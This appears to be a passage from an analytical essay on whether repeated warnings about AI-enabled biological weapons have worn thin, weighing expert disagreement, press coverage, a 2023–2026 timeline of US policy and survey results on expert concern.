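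This is a good reason to act without certainty, but it doesn't establish how much certainty is enough, and it would apply equally well to any imagined catastrophe. It therefore best supports measures that would be worth having anyway, such as faster detection of outbreaks, which would also help against natural pandemics. In August 2026 RAND set out nine ways to reduce the danger, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarised the view behind them as "potentially catastrophic yet manageable".

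Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, agrees with the sceptics that many barriers remain. But he asks how likely it is, given the number of people now working on such things, that none of them will succeed in the next five years. Axios reports that Jha worries most about an accidental release from a state's deliberate programme, and whether a lone novice could follow a chatbot's instructions has little bearing on that risk.

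Kaelber argues that predictions of a virus that ends civilisation encourage unrealistic policies, and that biologists who dismiss the subject foster "a complacency that leaves us vulnerable". Kaelber reports that people have seen insiders' warnings as anything from far-sighted humility to a hoax or a publicity stunt, and fears that the argument will draw attention away from practical measures.

Much of the disagreement arises because people are addressing different questions. Endy is talking about the risk today, Jha about the next five years, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about people without expertise, and Anthropic about trained scientists, so all four could be right. They still disagree about how quickly laboratory skill will stop being an obstacle, and no published study can settle that.

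### Has the response weakened?

If the number of warnings alone had tired people out, press coverage and official activity should have fallen as warnings increased. Nobody seems to have published a count of news stories, hearings or bills on AI and biological weapons from 2023 to 2026, so this prediction can only be checked against examples.

Press attention appears to have grown. In August and September 2026, the New York Times, the Financial Times, Science and Axios, among others, covered the subject. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes an AI safety expert who expected "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", a comparison with Anthropic's hacking model. Volz notes that biological misuse has drawn less attention than cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, but attributes this partly to a shortage of examples from outside research settings, not to disbelief.

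Doubts about the warnings date back to at least 2023, when Semafor described AI-assisted biological weapons as hypothetical and quoted biosecurity experts who thought people were underestimating the difficulty of the work. Sceptics in 2026 make much the same argument. If repeated warnings had eroded trust, more of these sceptics would probably cite specific AI-bio warnings that had failed, but hardly any do.

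Official interest has continued, though unevenly:

- **2023:** After Amodei's testimony, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included rules on biological risk. Two senators introduced a bill to assess the danger that AI posed to biosecurity, but it did not become law.
- **2024:** The White House issued a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made AI developers guard against catastrophic harms, including biological weapons.
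- **2025:** President Trump revoked Biden's order in January, but his own AI plan in July included a section on biosecurity. California passed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. In December a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology.
- **2026:** In July the Trump administration issued a new policy against high-risk research on pathogens. After Anthropic's September report, calls grew for the government to review new AI models instead of relying on voluntary consultation.

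The Trump administration kept biosecurity in its AI plan even though it rejected much of the previous administration's approach to AI safety. This suggests that AI-bio warnings kept some credibility with officials who were unsympathetic to the people issuing them. But many of those officials already worried about dangerous laboratory research because of the dispute over the origins of COVID-19, and they might have acted without any warning from an AI company.

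The warnings have achieved modest results. In September 2026 Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out in remarks quoted by Gounder that no US government policy required developers to have their models assessed for biological risks. The response was already weak in 2023, when no such requirement existed either, so its weakness in 2026 does not show that later warnings weakened it.

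Public polls provide little evidence about how people view biological risks from AI. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed between 2023 (52%) and 2025 (50%), but the question was about AI in general. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology published a survey of more than 100 national security experts. According to Bettelheim and Owens, 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years.

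That result is hard to reconcile with widespread fatigue among specialists, although without an earlier survey nobody can tell whether the figure has risen or fallen. The wording also shows why some people are losing patience. Amodei gave a horizon of two to three years in 2023, and the 2026 survey still used one of the same length. Because the survey combined "now" with "soon", readers cannot tell how many experts think the danger has already arrived.

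The apparent rise in attention therefore counts against simple warning fatigue, but trust may still have fallen. AI became visibly more capable over the same three years, and Bettelheim and Owens link the September interest in biology to a wider wave of warnings that AI might destroy humanity. Journalists and officials could have become more worried about AI while believing the companies less, and these changes might have had offsetting effects on the amount of coverage.

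No published study seems to have measured how much journalists or officials trust AI-bio warnings, or whether that trust has changed over time. The survey of national security experts covered the danger but not the people warning of it. Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of trust. Inglesby credited Anthropic with catching the five cases and publishing them, and told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. Officials may support such reviews because they believe the companies' warnings or because they don't think the companies' word is enough.
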